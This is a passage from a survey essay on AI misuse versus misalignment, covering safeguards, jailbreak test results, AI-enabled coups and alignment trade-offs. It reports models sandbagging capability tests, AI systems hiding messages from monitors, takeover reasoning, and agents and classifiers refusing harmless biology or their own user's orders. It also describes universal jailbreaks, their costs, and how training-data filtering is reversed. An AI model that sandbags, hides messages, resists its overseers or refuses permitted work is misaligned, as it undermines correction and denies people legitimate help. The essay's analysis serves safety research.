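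The comparison between jailbreaks and secret messages is weaker. AI systems might hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. Ngo treats this as a jailbreak sent by an AI, because in both cases an input gets a model to do something bad. Some defences do work for both, such as limiting what an agent can reach, which reduces the damage whether the agent is misaligned or an outsider has taken it over with a jailbreak.

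But a jailbreak has to overcome the receiving model's training, while two misaligned models may cooperate without either being tricked. Making models harder to trick would do little to prevent that cooperation. Shlegeris has proposed paraphrasing a model's output and removing irrelevant details before a second model reads it, so that hidden signals are less likely to survive. This would presumably also disrupt jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters, but probably not those that rely on a persuasive story.

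### Other methods that carry over

Shah and colleagues use several more methods in both programmes, with some changes:

| Method | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The team plays a hostile customer | The team prompts or trains the model to attempt harm, then checks whether the controls stop it |
| Inability safety case | Tests show that the model could not help an attacker enough | Many of the same tests, plus tests of whether the model could scheme or hide its abilities |
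| Security | Limits on which people can reach the model's weights | Limits on what the model itself can reach |
| Training on difficult inputs | Jailbreaks | Rare situations in which the model might behave badly |
| Filtering the training data | Removes dangerous knowledge | Removes text predicting that AI will be hard to align, which might teach models to behave that way |

An inability safety case argues that a model lacks the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. A company can use the same test results to make this argument about both misuse and misalignment, because the same capability matters to both. If a skilled person could not cause severe harm with a model's hacking abilities, the model probably could not do so alone.

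But the tests are less reliable for misalignment because they assume that the model is trying to do well. A misaligned model might sandbag by deliberately doing badly. Testers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successes, to bring out its full ability. A sandbagging model can defeat this by never trying the actions that would succeed. Resisting training on examples of good performance would be much harder, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparing several methods.

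Developers can make another argument for safety when the risk is misalignment. A model that does not understand its own situation, or cannot reason about how to hide its goals, is unlikely to deceive them successfully. Testers can check for those abilities without listing every kind of harm the model might do. But models will probably acquire them before they can do all of those harms, so this argument will stop working sooner than the argument that a model is unable to do harm.

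For security, Shah and colleagues want companies to treat the model much like an untrusted employee, with its own identity and permissions. Companies can restrict a model more than a person. A coding agent might be able to read the internet but write only to a short list of approved sites, while a human engineer has too many different tasks to work under that restriction.

### Methods with no counterpart

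Vetting customers, for example by checking their names against lists of known terrorists, lets a company refuse one person while still serving everyone else.

Closing a customer's account does not fix a misaligned model. The company can limit the model's permissions, but it cannot exclude the model and still use it. The fault may also be present in every copy, so it would remain in everyone else's conversations.

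Training a model well requires someone to judge whether its work is good, and people may be unable to do this when the model is more capable than they are. This is a problem for misalignment research that hardly arises in misuse. Shah and colleagues call attempts to solve it "amplified oversight". In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges. The person could not easily check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but might be able to assess a flaw that one copy found in a few lines of it. Experiments with this method have had mixed results.

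Developers who want to prevent misuse can usually find an expert who recognises a dangerous answer. But they struggle to find such answers among a huge number of conversations, or to notice when someone has split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless.

Shah and colleagues regard misalignment as a property of the AI system, so a developer can in principle assess it by examining how the model handles particular inputs. To assess misuse, a developer has to look at the wider setting, including who is using the model and why. Developers can learn about the user through vetting and about the model's reasons through amplified oversight.

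Ngo is therefore right that the two programmes involve "a lot of the same work". The overlap is greatest in the measures that limit what an agent can do once it is running. But this does not justify his proposal to drop the distinction. A laboratory that planned only for misuse would have no way to train models on work that people cannot judge, while planning only for misalignment would leave it unable to turn away a terrorist.

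### Bioweapons made by states

Ngo's second argument is about governance. He thinks that "misuse" and "misalignment" both hide a more important question, which is who has the AI.

Biological weapons are the standard example of misuse. In the usual account, a company publishes the weights of a capable model and terrorists use it to make a weapon, so governments should discourage companies from publishing weights. Ngo points out that most of the worst biological weapons have probably come, or would come, from military programmes. A state that wants AI for this purpose will have it whether or not anyone publishes a model. Published models might then help other people defend themselves.

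This example shows that the right policy can depend on the attacker, though Ngo claims only that the conclusions "might totally flip". The example doesn't settle whether companies should publish their models, because a government has to worry about terrorists and states at the same time, and a model that helps people defend against a state's weapon might also help a terrorist make one.

He makes the same point about misalignment. A misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that an AI company has deployed to a million people, or one in use throughout a major military.

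Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. Either people or AI systems might lead the coalition, and it might be unclear which. Ngo thinks those trying to stop it would usually not need to find out.

Ngo is more interested in the coalition's size. People who worry about small groups tend to fear that AI will spread too widely, while people who worry about large groups tend to fear that too few people will control it. Ngo suspects this disagreement could follow party lines in the United States, and he wants a description of the problem that both camps can accept.

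The idea is useful for governments, which have to deal with threats of every size, but it has gaps. Ngo does not define "illegitimate" in the talk, and admits he has no clear classification of coalitions. The definition also requires an attempt to gain power, so it excludes a lone attacker who only wants to kill people and a misaligned model that hides flaws in its work without seeking power, though a laboratory would still need plans for both.

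### Misuse by the people in charge

Shlegeris agrees that it matters who has the AI, but he would divide misuse further instead of merging it with misalignment.

The division resembles Amodei's distinction between small groups that cause destruction and powerful people who seize more power. Shlegeris's example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that seriously tried to produce biological weapons and failed. With AI, a similar group might succeed. His examples of powerful people are a head of government who stages a coup and the head of an AI company who uses its best systems to become a dictator.

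Refusal training and the removal of dangerous knowledge can help against a cult, but they do much less against a company head who can decide what the model refuses, or a government that takes over the model for its own purposes. Shlegeris complains that people often cite both dangers to show why misuse matters, then propose measures that address only the first. He worries that this leaves too little effort for the second, which he considers greater.

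Better security would help somewhat by making it harder for a foreign power to steal a model or for an insider to act alone. But the people at the top would not need to steal the model, because they would have full authority to use it.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) had already argued, as Amodei later did, that AI could free rulers from needing human supporters, and it applied the point to coups in established democracies. The leaders of an AI project could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests.

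Google DeepMind's four areas of risk do not cover a coup ordered by the developer. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its model to help overthrow the government, and the model obeys. This is neither misuse nor misalignment, since Shah and colleagues require both to be "against the intent of the developer". It isn't a mistake, because the model has not misunderstood what the developer wants. It isn't a structural risk either, since they describe those as harms that "no human or AI intends".

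The paper does warn that AI may concentrate power among those who control it, and it lists lasting dictatorship as an example of structural risk. But it plans to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors from gaining access to dangerous capabilities, and a developer already has that access.

The definition also gives odd results when the developer's intent is unclear, drawing distinctions that would not matter much to citizens facing a coup. If a government seized a model by force and used it for a coup, that would be misuse, but not if the company willingly handed the model over for the same purpose. A company head who acted behind the board's back might be misusing the model or carrying out the developer's intent, depending on whose wishes count as the company's.

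Bensinger's 2023 definition has the opposite problem. He classed harm as misuse if the developers intended it and as an accident otherwise. The company head's coup is then clearly misuse, but harm caused by a terrorist who tricks a well-meaning company's model counts as an accident.

Technical safeguards can help against powerful people. One reply to Shlegeris argued that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably also refuse to help its own chief executive with a takeover. The executive would need a version without that training, and the company could guard access to it. This works only if the refusals are hard to get around and people other than the executive control access to that version. The reply conceded that resistance to jailbreaks would do almost nothing about more ordinary abuses of power, such as increased surveillance of dissidents.

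Some methods from misalignment research may be more useful. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare a coup with an AI takeover step by step. In both, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in a coup it does so for a small group that controls it. They consider coups a comparably important risk that has received much less attention.

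Davidson and colleagues therefore expect many of the same measures to help with both, including audits for secret loyalties and monitoring of what AI systems do. A secret loyalty is a hidden goal that somebody has planted, much like the one in the auditing experiment by Marks and others. In that experiment, the team without access to the training data failed to find the goal. Outside auditors may also fail if a company's leaders planted the loyalty, because those leaders would control the data that the auditors need.

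### What a wider classification would need

A classification that covered misuse by developers and governments would need a standard other than the developer's wishes. OpenAI's phrase about laws and democratic values is one option, though a government that controls the legislature can change the law. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* sets out the view that the most important driver of the risk is the weakening of existing checks and balances. Powerful people often abuse their position today, but only within limits. On this view, the standard would be whether an AI system helps its controllers escape those limits. That describes the danger of a coup better than the developer's intent does, but it would be harder to turn into a test, because people will disagree about which uses weaken a check.

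It would also have to say who applies the protections. A developer can refuse a customer, but protection against the developer has to come from someone else. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a "bad principal problem", in which malicious actors have powerful AI that is aligned to them. These actors could include a developer, since the category depends on who controls the system. The paper's first remedy is for governments to keep such people from building very capable AI, for example by blocking their access to large computing clusters, but this offers no protection if the government is the malicious actor.

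A simpler solution is to give concentration of power its own heading, as *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does. It lists catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, and concentration of power among a few people as separate types of scenario that can overlap. The term "misuse" can then keep its narrow meaning, which developers can test for, without implying that blocking customers also prevents coups.

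A separate heading would not remove every difficult case. David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He thinks "misuse" makes such people sound like supervillains, while "accident" makes the result sound unpredictable. A leader who handed an army to AI systems that nobody fully understands, to stay in power, would be taking this kind of risk. If the systems obeyed, they would concentrate power in the leader's hands, and if they did not, they could take over themselves.

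## How well technical safeguards against misuse work

Laboratories have spent several years building safeguards against misuse, and outsiders have begun to test them. By late 2026 the best safeguards were much harder to defeat than those of early 2025. But some leading models still had weak safeguards, and no developer has found a lasting way to protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

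GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published with the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) in August 2026, covers five practices. Developers can filter a model's training data and train the model further to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they can monitor users' activity and control who gets access. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps developers decide how to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

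### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is most attractive for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, because anyone who downloads one can easily undo most other protections.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering of training data on language models with about 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with questions on topics related to biological threats. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It was about as effective as existing methods applied after training at keeping the models from knowing the answers, and it did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. The protection also survived retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

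This protection is limited. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining a model of this size on 300 million tokens would take about 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A determined attacker could continue for much longer.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested whether filtering can be reversed. They removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The filtered models were worse at tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect people, but remained largely as good with other proteins. Filtering had more effect on larger models. But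 further training on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters.

The result matters for policy because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to publish a model's weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute, the government's main body for testing AI, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The experiment shows that filtering can work well at release and still be easy to reverse. It used specialised models, so it does not show that language models would be as easy to retrain.

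Users can also get around filtering without retraining the model. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several leading laboratories, points out that a user can supply the missing knowledge while using the model. This becomes a bigger problem as models get better at searching for information and doing their own research.

### Refusal training

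OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques, but the company chose the tests. About one request in twelve still succeeds, and an attacker who finds a method that works can use it again.

A model's refusals can also become less reliable from one version to the next. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied several variants, including one with its biological classifiers switched off so that testers could see how well the model itself resisted misuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading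 biosecurity screening, though comparable versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of these requests.

Every variant with the full set of safeguards refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. The classifiers alone would then have kept users from getting the answers.

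### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

In January 2025 Anthropic published the first results for its classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a version that refused fewer. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, an unprotected model gave harmful answers to 86% and the protected one to 4.4%. With the classifiers,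 the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of users' ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing to answer. When Anthropic invited the public to attack this version the next month, four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Any company would find it hard to accept almost a quarter more computing on every conversation. Anthropic's next version, published in January 2026, screened every exchange with probes that need little computing and sent only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* chose this as one of its papers of the month because the combination reduces computing and errors. Anthropic reported that the new system needed a fortieth of the computing of one that ran a large classifier on every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent 1,700 hours on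 it. Amodei's figure of close to 5% for some models is also far below the 23.7% of a year earlier.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the classifiers can be broken. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert government researchers developed that attack, whereas Clymer and colleagues designed their safety case around novices with far fewer resources. But a novice can use an expert's method if it is automated and someone publishes it.

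### Harmless requests that models refuse

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over everyone who uses the model, most of whom never ask about viruses, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If, to take an invented number, one request in 500 came from a biologist, a system could refuse a quarter of biologists' requests and still refuse only 0.05% of all requests.

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures the problem in biology, where it is likely to be worst. Its 542 prompts, written by specialists with doctorates, fall into three groups. The first covers the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The second covers topics that only verified researchers should be able to discuss, and the third covers harmless biology, some of it close to the boundary, that should be open to everyone.

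SecureBio now repeats the test regularly because a model's behaviour can change after release. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between early October and early November 2026. Most scores hardly moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. It still failed to answer about 43% of them. Prompts near the boundary are harder to judge than ordinary laboratory questions, so this figure overstates how often a typical biologist would get no answer, but it is far higher than 0.05%.

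One researcher described such a refusal in a blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). He and a colleague asked several models about a method for removing human cells from patients' samples so that laboratories can look for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and the colleague, an expert on the method, graded the answer at 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both scored 85%, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

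This was one question with one judge, but it illustrates a drawback of strict safeguards that refusal rates do not measure. A biologist who keeps getting refusals can switch to an open-weight model. The stricter developer then loses a customer, and the biologist's later requests go to a model with much weaker safeguards and no company monitoring its use.

### Monitoring accounts and restricting access

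Account monitoring covers a user's activity over a longer period than refusal training and classifiers, which mostly work on one conversation at a time. It can therefore reveal a harmful request split into innocent-looking parts. It may also help a company notice automated attacks, because they usually take many attempts.

*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, refusing more of their requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI has also given its monitoring systems more context on these users. This seems sensible because it limits most false alarms to a small group of suspicious accounts, but it depends on OpenAI flagging the right people. Evidence on how often companies flag the right people comes almost entirely from the companies themselves.

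Monitoring sometimes detects misuse only after some harm has been done. In the best-known case, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude to carry out much of the work. Anthropic closed the accounts involved and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but the attackers had already targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Closing an account after the first few break-ins still prevents later ones, but a similar delay could be too long to stop a biological attack.

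Restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users reduces wrongful refusals, but outsiders may be able to obtain the same capabilities elsewhere. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only some details of how their tools work, sometimes to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, developed with SecureBio, of whether general-purpose AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, and as they do, keeping a tool private will give less protection.

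### Four models under the same attacks

Since every safeguard has weaknesses, developers are combining several, a strategy known as defence in depth, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If three safeguards each missed one harmful request in ten and their failures were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. But a jailbreak that gets past one safeguard may also get past the others, so developers have to test the whole system.

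FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, produced the most useful comparison so far by testing four leading models in the same way in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Researchers there built 1,500 attacks by combining techniques that were mostly already public. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

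Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers started with 40 requests and dropped attacks that failed on more than half of those in a given field. They tested the remaining attacks on more requests, and finally on all 72 in the field. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of those 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
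|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert-designed attacks on Grok 4.5 worked in at least one field. Finding a universal jailbreak for the model that covered cyberattacks alone cost an estimated $24. The previous Claude and GPT models had also resisted attack, so luck with a single release does not explain the good results.

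Timm and colleagues checked the software that graded the answers against human judgements of 600 responses. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the totals for the two weak models are probably too low. The other two models scored zero but may still have given occasional harmful answers, because an attack counted only if it worked reliably.

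The comparison has other limits. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, not methods that adapt to a model's responses, such as the one the AI Security Institute announced in February. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for estimating what a real criminal would spend. These limits are unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

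Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models whose safeguards failed, even though Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published the most detailed plan for preventing misuse fifteen months earlier. Their plan included nearly all the methods that developers with stronger safeguards use. Putting misuse on a research agenda evidently does not ensure that a company's products have good safeguards.

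### What came from research and what from engineering

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results mostly to persistence. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July, and both companies then spent more than a year testing and improving them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and closing the gap requires no scientific breakthrough.

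The AI Security Institute had seen similar progress when it tried to break models' safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies's team still broke every system it tested. Protection was also uneven within models. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This suggests that developers had concentrated on the dangers they feared most.

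Davies also found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and concluded that the gains in resistance came from investment in engineering. xAI's results fit this explanation. FAR.AI's expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four fields.

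Much of what engineers used to build these safeguards came from machine learning research, including methods for generating a classifier's training data from written rules, reading danger signals from a model's internal activity and training models to refuse more robustly. Research also lowered the cost of classifiers, without which companies might have reserved them for a few products. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has worked on hostile inputs to AI systems for a decade and until recently doubted that anyone could build effective defences. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host mentions the rise of models that reason before answering among the reasons Gleave became more hopeful. Developers can monitor this reasoning for signs that a model is about to comply with a harmful request.

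Other gains came from ordinary security practices that existed long before language models, such as layered defences, outside testers, identity checks and repeated tests for old flaws. OpenAI, for example, checks that GPT-6 Astra resists the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds, just as software companies check that old bugs have not come back. SecureBio's discovery came from another of these practices, which is to give outsiders early access and fix the flaws they find.

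This division only partly supports the argument that misuse is a technical problem for researchers. Research was needed to make strong safeguards possible and affordable, but in July 2026 a company in the position of xAI or Google DeepMind mainly had to adopt what its competitors already used.

### The least protected model

FAR.AI's results are an example of the problem Shah and colleagues had warned about, since someone Claude Fable 5 refused to help could have tried Grok 4.5. Strong safeguards still help because they may delay an attacker long enough to be caught, and they withhold any capabilities that only the best-protected model has.

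The value of the second benefit depends on how far behind the weaker models are. FAR.AI's four models came from leading developers, so the gap in July was probably small. It could disappear quickly if all the leading companies adopted the same defences. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for this purpose, based only on methods that competitors already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

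Such a standard would not solve the problem of open-weight models. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the AI Security Institute explains that monitoring, access controls and later repairs become largely infeasible once anyone can download the weights. Developers can still train the model to refuse misuse, but users can undo that training. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of May 2026 found that the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed between 98% and 100% of the time. A company that runs its own model can repair a flaw within days, but DeepSeek cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

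Good safeguards on closed models can therefore delay misuse until open-weight models catch up, and the AI Security Institute has tried to measure that delay. It found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. The institute warned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps in capability, made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the same schedule. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute sees the delay as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models.

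Half a year before open-weight models catch up is useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws in their software. It is much less useful in biology, where the safeguards are strongest, because developing vaccines or installing equipment to detect new pathogens can take years.

### What the safeguards have to hold back

The value of a safeguard also depends on what the model could do without it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed and did not plant a route in. It then asked the models to break into the network without human help.

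Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also broke into the network on every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

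The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. It also did not measure whether a member of the public could get the same help from the released version. But it shows how much now depends on the safeguards. A failed safeguard did little damage when models could not break into such a network, but it could be very serious now that a model can do so for the price of a restaurant meal.

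The July comparison is limited evidence about the latest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held against FAR.AI's attacks, but that model failed to break into Zero Energy. The Astra models came later, and the more they can do, the more effort attackers will be willing to put into defeating their safeguards. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one of them could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. The British cybersecurity agency responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

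### Misuse that got through

People have already used AI models to help with serious crimes. Timm and colleagues cite the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 after using AI to plan the blast, and a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT assisted mass shooters. They also cite University of Cambridge research on the terrorist group Boko Haram, which has used frontier AI in its operations. The Decoder mentions research showing that terrorist groups get past commercial chatbots' safeguards to plan attacks.

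These cases fall well short of what Shah and colleagues call severe harm, and some would have been hard for any safeguard to stop. A person planning a shooting may ask ordinary questions about travel, weapons shops or opening hours. The strongest classifiers detect a narrow range of specialised knowledge and were not designed to recognise a violent person asking for everyday help. Doing that would require much closer surveillance of users and produce many more false alarms.

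It is also hard to tell from such cases how often safeguards succeed. Someone who gives up after a refusal rarely appears in a court record or a newspaper, and companies can report only the misuse they notice. None of the cases Timm and colleagues list involves a chemical or biological weapon, the danger developers have focused most of their work on. Safeguards may have prevented such attacks, but perhaps few people tried, or perhaps the models did not yet help enough for an amateur to succeed.

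## Whether reducing one risk increases the other

Work on one of these risks could make the other worse in three ways. Aligning AI systems may make them more useful to people who want to do harm. Safeguards against misuse may cause models to misbehave in other ways. And a company or country that fears misuse by a rival may hurry to build powerful AI first, leaving less time for alignment.

### Aligned systems in the wrong hands

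Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present the problem with alignment as a dilemma. They define AGI as a system that surpasses humans at virtually every cognitive task and pursues goals, a higher standard than Google DeepMind's. They call a system aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their definition of misuse is also broader than Google DeepMind's, and includes harm caused by the developers themselves or by a government that controls them.

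If the AGI is misaligned, they reason as follows:

1. The system has goals that its designers did not intend.
2. It is capable enough to overpower humanity.
3. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. The system therefore has a strong reason to take power from people, who might die out or permanently lose control of their future.

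If the AGI is aligned, the reasoning is different:

1. The system pursues the goals of the people who control it.
2. It is just as capable of overpowering everyone else.
3. Some of those people, or others who gain access later, may have malicious or thoughtless goals.
4. They could therefore use the system to dominate the rest of humanity.

Other things being equal, better alignment would make a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by people more likely, because misuse on this scale needs a system that obeys. A would-be dictator could not carry out a long plan with an AGI that ignored him.

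Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the claim that a misaligned AGI would seize power. The first objection is that moderate power may serve a goal about as well as extreme power. They reply that this depends on the goal. Having fun tonight requires little power, but more power would nearly always help a system that aims to maximise pleasure without limit in time or space. The second is that an AGI might act on a collection of learned habits and never pursue any goal consistently. They expect anything worth calling an AGI to be able to plan, and a system that plans would notice that power is useful. But they accept that a system with limited goals, or one that does run on habits, might be misaligned and still fairly unlikely to take over.

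### Why the conflict is not inevitable

The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the danger depends on whose goals the system serves. Nothing limits how badly a system that serves one group may treat everyone else, but a system that served everyone whose interests matter morally would have no outsiders to harm.

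Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a dictator to use over many years. In the worst case, it could obey well enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be likely to take over later.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its owner's goals now but may not follow when they change, while a dynamically aligned system does follow. Static alignment can therefore turn into misalignment. Dynamic alignment avoids this, but it gives an owner with bad intentions a tool they can keep redirecting.

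Because of these possibilities, they say the trade-off depends on circumstances, and they look for it in the methods researchers actually use.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on misuse, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback from people or from another AI model | Rewards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless | Raises the risk, because helpful and honest answers are more useful to an attacker; training for harmlessness works against this, but users can get around it |
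| Representation engineering | Alters a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest | Raises the risk, because the same method can make a model less honest; it requires access to the model's internals |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from outside | Raises the risk, because whoever controls the system can give it new goals |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | May lower the risk by making jailbreaks harder, though it could also fix a badly chosen goal in place |
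| AI control | Limits the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned | Promising, but difficult to apply without other drawbacks |

In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles. They admitted that the method made it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Making AI systems less independent may involve a similar trade-off. It reduces the risk from misalignment, but it would also remove the systems' own resistance to misuse. An AGI that steadily pursued a goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

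The argument is stronger for misuse by developers and governments than for misuse by customers. In Google DeepMind's terms, a model that refuses to help a terrorist because its developer wants it to refuse is behaving as an aligned model should. Better alignment of this kind reduces misuse by customers, but it does not protect against the developer, who can retrain the model to serve other goals.

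Companies already train their models to follow instructions because customers want that, so the practical question is how further alignment research would affect the risk of misuse. Some of that research, such as work on detecting a model's hidden goals, would give an attacker little help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think catastrophic misuse of a completely unaligned system would be extremely hard, perhaps often impossible in practice, but a comparison with such a system is less helpful for answering this question.

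Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that researchers should give up on alignment, which might be worth the extra misuse even if the trade-off were unavoidable. They want more research on methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour. They also want technical alignment papers to briefly assess how people could misuse their methods, and safety tests to cover misuse by designers and thieves.

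They are more optimistic about governance, because independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on customers could reduce one risk without obviously increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it helps outside researchers study alignment and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but also lets more people misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure that everyone runs it in an aligned form.

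### Safeguards as a cause of misalignment

Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2026), argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that misuse safeguards can themselves make a model misaligned. The incident involved his cofounder, known as Davidad, and what Campos had called a "Kafkaian agent swarm" in an earlier post. Campos writes that Davidad heard the functional equivalent of the line adapted in the title, which a spaceship's computer uses to refuse an astronaut's order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It took Campos two days to decide that the agents' safeguards were to blame.

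Campos had long expected something like this. He thinks a model that refuses dangerous requests however users phrase them must have the relevant values built in deeply. Those values could then cause both misalignment in particular situations and "Omohundro drives", the tendencies towards self-protection and power that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Campos believes that current models resist persuasion far better than any person could, and he compares the side effects to trauma. He says the models become paranoid near forbidden subjects and act against their users.

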